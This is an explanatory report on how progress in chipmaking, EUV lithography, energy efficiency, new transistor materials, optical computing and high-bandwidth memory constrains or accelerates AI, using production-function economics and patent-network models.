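# How materials, energy, batteries, nanotechnology and quantum computing could speed up or delay AI

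## How progress in one field comes to depend on another

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on fields that AI researchers do not control. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, run on processors that only a few factories can make. The data centers that house these processors can each use as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes. Robots controlled by language models can operate only until their batteries run out.

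One field depends on another when its progress or output needs progress or output in the other. This dependency can help or hinder. Makers of video-game hardware had spent years improving graphics processors before AI researchers found that the same chips suited neural networks, so AI gained from work that others had paid for. A shortage of memory chips or grid connections, by contrast, slows AI down. Forecasters have at various times said that new chip materials, batteries, quantum computers and machines that build atom by atom could speed AI up, or that their absence could hold it back.

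### What compute consists of

Most links between AI and other fields pass through compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications, or in installed chip capacity. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a large body of text cut into word fragments called tokens. Researchers usually estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single processor that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 380 years. Ten thousand of them working together, with no loss of efficiency, would need two weeks.

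*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured how much training compute matters, using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. Ten times more compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements in method shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

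Further down the scale, however, the compute that a major developer needed for a modest fixed score fell 50-fold in the same data. The data also stop in March 2025 and cover only training. They leave out the computation that a "reasoning" model uses while it works on an answer, which is a significant omission. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, shows its combined index of capability rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

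Better methods reduce the compute needed to train AI, but how much they save may depend on growth in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older network design (the LSTM) to the transformer, and a new balance between model size and amount of training text. Both save more as training runs get larger. The estimate involves extrapolation, but if it is right, the same ideas would have brought much smaller gains without the growth in compute.

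Compute in turn needs processors, memory, electricity and buildings. The processor does the arithmetic. Memory beside it stores the model's parameters and supplies them to the processor, which sits idle when memory is too slow. Cables and switches join thousands of processors into one machine. Substations supply the building with electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that the building must then remove.

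Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and the rest is for the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, labour and land. A separate Epoch AI model spreads the capital cost over the life of the equipment and adds running costs, which brings the total for a one-gigawatt site to about $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% and 14% extra power for cooling and losses. These figures imply an electricity bill of roughly $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total. But a data centre can't compute anything without electricity, so an input's share of the total cost is a poor measure of how much would be lost without it.

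The inputs also grow at different speeds. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both rates held, the largest training runs' share of new chips would double every year, unless developers let the runs last longer. The lead time, from deciding to expand a supply to having it, is about two years for a gigawatt site, so a developer who finds in December that power is short can do little about it by spring.

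### Needed for research, for production or for use

People who say that AI "needs" more chips or more power can mean different things, and the difference affects what a shortage delays.

AI developers need chips for research because they find out what works by running experiments, many of which end in no product. Epoch AI examined research and development spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up a small share of compute spending at all three. A laboratory short of chips therefore learns more slowly. Whether more researchers, human or automated, could make up for the missing chips is disputed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that researchers can readily substitute for compute under one model of AI research but can barely do so under another.

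An input is needed for production when people know how to make something but cannot make it, or enough of it, without that input. Chip factories need lithography machines in this sense, and data centres need electrical transformers. The final training run of an AI model also counts as production, because the developer has already chosen the method and only has to make the model.

An input is needed for use when a technology that has already been built cannot work without it. A finished AI model needs processors and power to produce each answer, a step called inference, and a model inside a walking robot also needs motors and a battery. Raw chip capacity can be a misleading measure of how much AI can be run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

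One input can serve in several of these roles. Chips that run a model ordinarily support its use, but they become a research input when the model's task is AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates compute for experiments, compute for running AI models as research assistants, and compute for training the next model, and treats a shortage of any of them as a possible bottleneck.

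A two-year delay to a data centre postpones the models that would have been trained there, but training methods that are already known will still work when the site opens. A delay caused by waiting for a new discovery has no scheduled end. Poor robot batteries keep AI out of some warehouses and kitchens, but they do little to slow the training of language models unless developers come to need large amounts of data from working robots.

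### The lagging part of a system

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology at the University of Pennsylvania, called the part of a system that holds back the rest a "reverse salient". In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1985 interview in American Heritage, he said he got the phrase from a college lecture on the First World War battle of Verdun. German troops had pushed a deep bulge into an otherwise even French line, and the French concentrated their strength on correcting it. In Thomas Edison's lighting system, the reverse salient was the filament, which did not last. Edison could not develop the whole system until he had dealt with it.

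Hughes preferred the term "reverse salient" to "bottleneck", which he found too rigid. The term comes from warfare, where a front advances in some places and falls back in others. A part of a technology lags only relative to its neighbours, so an engineer who studies that part alone may see nothing wrong.

Hughes's best example is the ship's compass, which he describes in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991). During the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and then installed electric motors and lights. Iron and electric currents both disturb a magnetic compass, so the compass became less accurate even though its design was no worse than before. Better guns with longer range then turned small errors in heading into large errors in aim. Elmer Sperry and other inventors worked on the problem with money from a naval arms race. By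 the eve of the First World War they had the gyrocompass, which finds direction from the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetism. In the general model Hughes drew from this, deliberate improvements to some components cause unplanned problems in others, inventors turn to those problems, and the work continues as long as somebody keeps improving something.

The lagging part can be a political institution rather than a device. According to Hughes, large electric power networks came late to England because the British valued their local governments, and many small authorities did not suit a large, integrated system.

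This account is more useful than a list of shortages because it includes how people respond to them. A visible lag attracts talent and money, which is one reason to doubt forecasts that assume today's shortage will continue. But Hughes wrote as a historian who already knew which problems inventors had solved. His concept doesn't measure how much a lag slows progress while it lasts, or how far abundance elsewhere can make up for it.

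### How far one input can replace another

Economists have a standard formula for that. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can stand in for less of the other, and complements if production needs them together. The elasticity of substitution expresses this as a number: near zero, one input can hardly replace the other at all, and the higher the number, the more easily it can. The production function with constant elasticity of substitution is

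Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r), with elasticity 1/(1 − r).

Y is output. K and L are the two inputs, originally capital and labour, but they could also be processors and electric power. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets their relative importance, and r sets how well one can replace the other.

If a is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. The effect of multiplying K by 100 while L stays at 1 depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output slightly less than doubles, to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1/0.505, or about 1.98. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)² = 5.5², or about 30. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes a product of powers, here √(K × L), and output rises tenfold.

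| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times more of one input | Output with 10,000 times more |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

When the elasticity is below 1, increasing the plentiful input alone cannot raise output past a ceiling. In the case with elasticity 0.5, after the hundredfold increase, doubling K from 100 to 200 adds half a per cent to output, while doubling L from 1 to 2 nearly doubles it. L is then the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits output at a given time, so that more of any other input adds little.

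The strict bottleneck, in which output equals the scarcest input, is the extreme case of the same formula. If L is the smaller input, the formula can be written as Y = L × (a(K/L)^r + (1 − a))^(1/r). As r falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity falls to zero. The term (K/L)^r also approaches zero, because K/L is greater than 1, and the remaining factor, (1 − a)^(1/r), approaches 1. Y therefore approaches L, however large K is.

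If each input is paid what its last unit adds to output, the formula gives the scarce input in the worked example 99% of the revenue at an elasticity of 0.5 and only 9% at an elasticity of 2. An input's rising share of cost can therefore be a sign that it is a scarce complement. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly, rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Over the same period, the tightest point in chip supply moved from packaging to memory. However, designers have also put more memory beside each processor, which would raise HBM's share even without a shortage.

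Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same mathematics to whole economies. They treat production as a set of tasks with an elasticity below 1 and call the scarce ones "weak links". Even if every task but one had infinite output, total output would be no larger than the output of that one task. In their preliminary accounts for American private business, 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have vanished if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, even with machines improving at their historical pace, because the tasks people still did by hand would have limited output. The result depends on two steps that a sceptic could question. The model assumes the low elasticity, though Jones and Tonetti offer evidence for it, and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated, a step they themselves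 call heroic.

An elasticity of substitution also depends on the period considered. The operator of a data centre whose transformer fails this week gains nothing from spare processors. Over several years, the same operator can install generators, move work to another region or run models that need less power per answer. The claim that AI cannot do without grid power may therefore be true over a month but false over a decade, and many disagreements about bottlenecks arise because people have different periods in mind.

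### Growth that passes from field to field

A production function takes the amounts of its inputs as given, so it doesn't show how fast those inputs improve or whether faster progress in one field speeds up progress in another. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, built a model of how progress carries over between fields and tested it on patents.

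In their model, the rate at which a field produces new knowledge depends on research effort in the field, on the knowledge it has already built up, and on the knowledge in other fields that it draws on. Patent citations supply the weights. If 30% of the citations in one class of patents go to chemistry, chemistry gets a weight of 0.3 in that class. When growth has settled to a steady rate, the model reduces to

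gᵢ = αλᵢ + β × (weighted average of g over all the fields that i cites, itself included).

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of knowledge in field i, and λᵢ is the growth rate of research effort in that field. α measures how strongly new knowledge depends on research effort, and β measures how strongly it depends on existing knowledge.

Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with two technologies. Research effort grows at 2% a year in the first and 5% in the second, α and β are both 0.5, and each field draws half its knowledge from itself and half from the other. The first technology then grows at 2.75% a year and the second at 4.25%. These rates are consistent with each other, because half their average is 1.75%, and adding half of each field's research growth (1% and 2.5%) gives 2.75% and 4.25% again. Without the link, the fields would grow at 2% and 5%, so the link speeds up the slower field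 and slows down the faster one.

If research effort in the first field now grows twice as fast, at 4% a year, progress in that field speeds up to 4.25% a year. Progress in the second field also speeds up, to 4.75%, even though research effort there grows no faster than before. The first field gains 1.5 percentage points and the second gains 0.5. Without links between the fields, the first would have gained 2 points and the second none. In this symmetrical example, the links spread the same total gain across both fields without increasing it.

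The model multiplies its inputs together, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between one field's knowledge and another's. It therefore has no strict bottlenecks. When one field stagnates, the fields that rely on it keep advancing, but more slowly, in proportion to its weight in their citations.

Pichler and colleagues tested this on United States patents from 1836 to 2017, about 9.8 million patents in roughly 650 technological fields, with more than 91 million citations. Fields whose neighbours in the citation network grew fast tended to grow fast themselves. When the researchers randomly rewired the citation links, repeating this a thousand times, the correlation was close to zero. Their estimate of β, which measures how strongly existing knowledge drives growth, was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on whether they measured growth over one, five or ten years. Above 1, growth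 in the model would keep accelerating as knowledge accumulated, so the effect of existing knowledge appears to be strong. In the model, five fields, including multipurpose hand tools and emergency protective circuits, grew more from extra research in another field than from extra research in their own. All five depend heavily on patents in medical diagnosis and surgery.

They then fitted the model to data up to 2002 and forecast the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. They compared these forecasts with those of a conventional time-series method, which extrapolates each field from its own past. They measured improvement as the reduction in percentage error, so if the error was 60% with the conventional method and 32% with the new one, the improvement was 28 percentage points.

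When the network model received the actual future growth of each field's neighbours, the average gain was 28%. The gain was about 3% one year ahead and peaked near 63% for 2009. Nobody could have made this forecast in 2002, because the neighbours' growth had not happened yet. A more practical version used only what was known in 2002, and its average gain was still 20%. It improved the forecast for 63% of fields but did significantly worse than the old method in 18%.

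The network model's better forecasts don't prove that progress in one field causes progress in another, because fields that cite each other also tend to share customers, scientists and funding. A boom in consumer electronics, for example, would raise patenting in both displays and batteries even if neither field had used ideas from the other, and the network model would still forecast both more accurately. Randomly rewiring the network rules out coincidence, but not common causes like this one.

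Citations are an imperfect record of who learned from whom. In *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023) note that citation habits differ between fields and examiners, that citations have become more frequent over time, and that applicants include or omit them for strategic reasons. They instead used the text of 6.5 million patent abstracts from 1976 to 2021, covering 128 sectors, and found larger effects of technological interdependence than citation measures give. A burst of invention in linked sectors raised a sector's own patenting within about five years, and the effect then faded. Stronger links to the rest of the network took more than five years to have an effect, but it lasted longer. The agreement between the citation and text methods makes the pattern more believable, though both are observational.

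Patent counts also don't measure capability. They record how many inventions people claimed, not whether chips became faster or batteries held more charge. Pichler and colleagues leave open how patenting translates into lower costs, and because they hold the list of fields fixed, their model cannot represent a breakthrough that creates a new one. For AI, patent counts miss the techniques that companies keep secret. These may matter, since Mertens and colleagues attribute 14–18% of the differences in performance between language models to the particular company that built them.

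Citations also track the flow of knowledge, so they are evidence of what fields need for research. They mostly don't show what fields need for production and use. For example, a data centre cannot open without an electrical transformer, even if no patent on neural networks has ever cited a patent on electrical transformers.

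## Smaller transistors and what could follow them

For half a century, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. They did it mainly to sell computers and phones, but AI researchers benefited too. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a piece of silicon less than three centimetres across. Making such a chip requires machines that print extremely fine patterns, and knowledge of neural networks can't substitute for them. Chip manufacturing is therefore the clearest case of another field making AI possible.

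### What happens when a transistor switches

A transistor in a processor is an electrical switch. A short silicon channel joins two contacts. A third electrode, the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer called the gate dielectric. In one common type, a positive voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel and lets current flow. Below a threshold voltage, the current nearly stops. A second type works the other way round. Complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) circuits, the standard technology, pair the two types so that one is off when the other is on, and most current flows only during switching.

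The gates and wires that a transistor drives hold charge, as a capacitor does. To charge a capacitance C to a voltage V, the power supply moves a charge CV through the voltage V, which takes energy CV². Half of that energy turns to heat during charging, and the capacitance stores the other half until the circuit switches back, when it also turns to heat. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame put the loss at CV² per on-off cycle. Because the loss is proportional to the square of the voltage, halving the voltage of the same circuit cuts the loss to a quarter.

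*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) gave the rules for shrinking a transistor without overheating the chip. If an engineer divides every length and voltage by k, capacitance falls by a factor of k, so the energy used per switch, CV², falls by k³. The transistor also switches k times as fast, so its power falls by k². Its area falls by k² too, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. With k at 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and gets no hotter. Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without this, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually have melted.

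Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor still leaks a little current when its gate voltage is below the threshold. At room temperature, this leakage falls at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts below the threshold. The rate depends on the heat energy of the electrons, not on the size of the device. At that rate, lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.18 volts multiplies the leakage by a hundred. The essay *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* quotes the 1974 paper's warning that designers "must accept the fact that the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". Meanwhile, the gate dielectric had shrunk to a few atoms, thin enough for electrons to pass straight through.

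Once voltage stopped falling, raising clock speeds made chips hotter. Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 (Markov, 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*). The industry's roadmap had once projected 10-gigahertz processors by the 45-nanometre generation, but they reached only 3 to 4 gigahertz. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz.

### More processors and fewer digits

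Transistors kept shrinking after chip clock speeds stopped rising, so designers used the extra transistors to do more things at once. The power a CMOS circuit uses is roughly proportional to its clock speed times its voltage squared, and a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. Two processor cores running at half the speed and 70% of the voltage of a single core can therefore do the same work with about half the power (2 × 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.49). Splitting work across cores doesn't help when each step of a program has to wait for the one before. It works well for neural networks because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which can be split into huge numbers of separate multiplications and additions.

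Designers also reduced the circuitry and energy each operation needs by using shorter numbers. The circuitry in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates about 300 transistors for a 4-bit multiplier and 4,800 for a 16-bit one. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors that shorter numbers cause. Energy use also differs between formats of the same length. Google engineers estimate that bfloat16, which keeps fewer significant digits but covers a wider range of sizes, takes about a third less energy than the standard 16-bit format (cited in *Bridging the Band Gap*, Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021). But designers can't keep shortening numbers for long. Three halvings take a 32-bit number to 4 bits, and two more leave a single bit.

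Neither method required a new material. AI therefore benefited from the end of Dennard scaling, at least compared with programs that needed one very fast processor. But it still needed more transistors, so chipmakers had to keep printing smaller ones.

### The machine that came thirteen years late

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through or off a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, the resist. The finest half-pitch, meaning half the distance from one line to the next, is

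half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ depends on the mask, the resist and other parts of the process. Deep ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With an aperture of 1.35 and a demanding k₁ of 0.31, it prints a half-pitch of about 44 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, prints about 13 with the same k₁, even though the aperture of the standard machines is only 0.33. (The names of chip generations, such as "7 nm" or "3 nm", no longer describe any length on the chip. In the 3 nm generation, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart.)

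Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first EUV images in 1986 to an audience that did not believe him. By the mid-1990s the industry's roadmap called for a new printing technology by 2005. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that an American industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates in 1997, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions, all of which failed. That same year Intel set up a consortium to develop EUV, aiming to have a factory-ready machine "on the floor in 2004".

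For two decades, forecasts put volume production with EUV lithography a few years away. Nanowerk (2014) describes the hopes of the late 1990s, and SemiWiki describes a 2003 forecast that had slipped by two years by 2005. *EUV lithography* (Kemp and Wurm, 2006) gives the view from SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers. The last forecast below comes from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, as reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Leading Chipmakers Eye EUV Lithography to Save Moore’s Law* (2016).

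| Date of forecast | Expected volume use | Years it actually took |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | 2005–2006 | 20 or more |
| 2003 | 2009 | 16 |
| 2006 | Before 2010 | 13 |
| 2016 | 2018 | 3 |

ASML shipped prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines in 2006, a pre-production machine in 2010 and its first production model in 2013. The first product with EUV-printed chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) reports that Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, had once predicted volume production in 2006. At a workshop in 2019, he held up one of the phones and admitted that it was "13 years late".

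The biggest cause of delay was the light source. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. Each mirror loses about 30% of the light, leaving less than 2% after a dozen. To make enough light, ASML's source fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into plasma. In 2006 the best sources reached about 80 watts of the required 115 to 180, but only in short bursts. Five years later Cymer, a leading supplier, could deliver 11 watts steadily. Its engineers then found that a weaker first pulse would flatten each droplet and expose more tin to the main pulse. This raised the share of laser energy converted to EUV light from 1% to about 5%. Steady output passed 250 watts, the target by then, in July 2017, according to the ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography*.

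The target for the light source's power had risen partly because of the resist. In Kemp and Wurm's example, the machine spends 27 seconds per wafer on moving and focusing, and a 115-watt source takes 9 seconds to expose a resist that needs 5 millijoules per square centimetre. That makes 36 seconds a wafer, or 100 wafers an hour. But the best resist of 2006 needed 11 millijoules. Even at 10, exposure takes 18 seconds and output drops to 80 wafers an hour, unless the source's power doubles to 230 watts. Resist makers had trouble improving their chemicals because there were so few EUV machines to test them on.

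Masks were a third problem. An EUV mask is a mirror with 40 pairs of layers, and a speck 25 nanometres wide beneath them can raise a bump only 1.5 nanometres high. Such a bump changed the width of a printed line by 20%, but inspection with visible light missed it. Dust was as serious a problem, because a single particle on the mask could ruin every chip on a wafer, and the transparent film that protects ordinary masks would not survive EUV light.

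Chipmakers kept shrinking features while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was delayed. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture. They distorted the patterns on the mask to compensate for blurring, and they split one dense pattern into two, three or four coarser ones, printed in turn. These methods took deep ultraviolet light down to the 7 nm generation, which TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, began producing in 2018. But they made manufacturing more complex. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with deep ultraviolet light, compared with 9 with EUV. The success of deep ultraviolet lithography also made EUV less urgent, VerWey notes, so it probably lengthened the delay.

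There is little sign that the delay held AI back. It made chips more expensive and may have lengthened the time between generations, but the fivefold yearly growth in training compute dates from 2020, when EUV was already in use. A delay of the same length starting in 2019 would have hurt far more, as China's situation suggests. The Netherlands does not allow EUV exports to China. Multiple patterning is a good substitute at larger nodes, but Chinese manufacturers cannot effectively go below 7 nm without EUV, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. TSMC is now producing at 2 nm.

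### High-NA machines in 2026

ASML's next machines, called high-NA, raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 and print features about 40% smaller. In January 2022, ASML and Intel planned to use them in manufacturing in 2025 (ASML, 2022). The first volume product came in July 2026, when Intel was using them to print some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors (ASML, *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). The milestone is limited because Intel also qualified those layers on the older EUV machines, so Panther Lake does not need high-NA (The Next Web, *ASML’s $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors*). Intel has run more than a million wafers through the new machines, but that figure includes testing and research.

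Other manufacturers are moving more slowly. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to make memory chips with high-NA from 2028. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, had doubted that the machine was worth its price but now intends to use it from 2030. TSMC and ASML also want to double the width of the masks to 12 inches, with a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033, according to ASML (2026). If EUV's history is any guide, the dates for the wider masks are the most doubtful, because mask makers, inspection tools and machines must all change together.

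For the next year or two, ordinary EUV machines matter more to the supply of AI chips than high-NA machines do. They cost about $200 million each, about half as much as high-NA machines, and ASML has sold nearly all it can make through 2027, according to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*.

### How much more efficient silicon can become

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that computing uses. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and an experiment confirmed it in 2012. The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, or about 200 million times the limit. The comparison is a bit unfair because each operation involves many bits. Tye and colleagues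 put the minimum for multiplying and adding 32-bit numbers with ordinary logic gates at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the H100 still uses more than 200,000 times that for its 16-bit operations.

A theoretical minimum so far below current practice is a poor guide to what engineers can build. Markov's review makes the broader point that many fundamental limits are too loose to be useful, and that engineers have got round some that looked firm, such as the rule that light cannot print features much smaller than its wavelength. The tighter limits come from materials and circuits. Even machines that build with atomic precision, for instance, could not pack devices closer than about one per nanometre, because of the spacing between atoms.

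Ho and colleagues looked for a tighter limit of this kind. They split the energy of one 4-bit operation into two parts:

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²).

For each quantity, they set a range that the best possible CMOS chip might reach. A reliable switch has to use more energy than Landauer's minimum, or random heat would flip it, so they allowed 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They allowed 30 to 3,000 switches per operation and the same number of wires. The average wire could be 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, and the supply could be 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. Wire capacitance has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, and they assumed it could fall tenfold at most. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and looked at the spread of results.

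The central estimate of the efficiency limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. If energy use grows with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, so the limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way is a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The efficiency of graphics processors had been doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years from the H100, to around 2043.

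Newer chips have used up little of this room for improvement. Nvidia rates its B200, the H100's successor, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at 1,000 watts, which is short of the ceiling by a factor of roughly 130. The B200 is only four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, though the square rule would suggest sixteen, so its 4-bit performance is short of the ceiling by a factor of about 500. Part of the possible gain therefore lies in making arithmetic on short numbers as efficient as the square rule suggests.

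The ceiling is probably too high in one respect, because Ho and colleagues counted the wires inside the arithmetic unit but left out the much longer connections to memory. By their figures, reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, more than thirty times the energy of a 16-bit operation in the arithmetic circuits. On the other hand, they excluded designs that recover the charge instead of turning it into heat, which could in principle exceed the ceiling. Estimates of how far AI could improve its own chips rely on ceilings like this one, so they have similarly wide margins of error.

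The limit has little effect on prices as long as electricity remains a small part of the cost of AI computing. It would matter more if chips became cheap, because electricity would then determine the price of each operation.

### Nanotubes, atom-thin sheets and light

Carbon nanotubes or two-dimensional semiconductors could replace the silicon channel in a transistor. Carbon nanotubes are rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide. Two-dimensional semiconductors such as molybdenum disulfide are sheets three atoms thick. A gate controls such a thin channel well, so the transistor can be shorter without leaking too much current.

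A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a 16-bit processor from about 14,000 carbon nanotube transistors in 2019, and one at Fudan University in Shanghai made a 32-bit processor from about 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors in 2025. Both ran ordinary programs, but Nvidia's H100 chip has more than five million times as many transistors as the nanotube processor.

Nanotube chips are hard to mass-produce mainly because manufacturers must remove the metallic tubes and place the rest precisely. About a third of nanotubes grown by ordinary methods are metallic, and a metallic tube cannot switch off. Even if sorting left one metallic tube in 10,000, a chip with 80 billion single-tube transistors would have 8 million faulty ones. The MIT group designed its circuits to tolerate some metallic tubes, but manufacturers would also have to lay the tubes in dense, even rows across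 a whole wafer. The atom-thin sheets are hard to grow over the same area without defects, and it is also hard to attach low-resistance metal contacts to them.

Even a perfect new transistor would not by itself reduce the energy used by a chip's wires. At the midpoints of Ho and colleagues' ranges, switches and wires use about the same energy, so a transistor that used none would only halve the total, unless it also allowed lower voltages or shorter wires. Meanwhile, silicon technology keeps improving. Markov recalls that researchers once used viruses, which are more than 20 nanometres across, to arrange materials at a scale that seemed out of reach for lithography. Within ten years, lithography with ordinary deep ultraviolet light was producing 14 nm chips.

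Optical computing goes further and replaces the electronic arithmetic. A lens or a network of light guides can multiply and add many signals as light passes through, with very little loss. Tye and colleagues examined one proposed optical neural network with a theoretical minimum of 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per multiplication and addition, well below the minimum for digital logic. But its designers estimated that feeding in the network's weights would take at least 10⁻¹⁵ joules of electrical energy, or at least 20,000 times as much. That would still be excellent by today's standards. Noise is a harder problem, because it builds up in calculations with continuous signals, and the circuits that correct it can use up the energy saved.

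In 2025, the American company Lightmatter reported a processor that did its matrix arithmetic with light and ran standard image and language models. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion per joule for the H100, which is three years older. This is consistent with a 2021 comparison by Tye and colleagues, who found that machine-learning hardware based on many new devices generally performed worse than CMOS and showed no trend of improvement. They attributed this partly to how the work is organised. Chip designers start with a calculation and look for hardware to perform it, while device physicists start with a material and look for a use for it.

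Light has been used more successfully to move data than to calculate with it. Optical fibres already link the racks of large data centres, and in 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical converters inside the chip package, which shortens the distance data travels as electrical signals.

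## Memory and packaging for AI chips

The busiest link in an AI computer is between the processor and its memory, which sit a few millimetres apart. This link consists of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor on a single base. Since late 2024, HBM and packaging have often limited the supply of AI chips more than the processors have.

### Why a fast processor needs fast memory

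A processor has to read a language model's parameters from memory to produce one token of an answer. A model with 50 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 100 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 reads its memory at about 8 terabytes a second, so one pass over the parameters takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about two operations per parameter, which the B200 can finish in 0.04 milliseconds. With only one user, the processor would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data from memory.

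Operators avoid this waste by handling many requests together, so that one pass over the parameters serves them all. This processor needs about 280 simultaneous requests to stay busy, and each one adds its own working data to the memory, so the memory has to be large as well as fast.

HBM gets its speed from having many wires. A stack is eight or twelve memory chips on top of each other, with vertical connections through the silicon. In the B200's generation of HBM, each stack has 1,024 data wires, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. Each wire carries 8 billion bits a second, so one stack delivers about 1 terabyte a second, and the B200's eight stacks deliver about 8. An ordinary server processor gets about half a terabyte a second from all its memory modules together.

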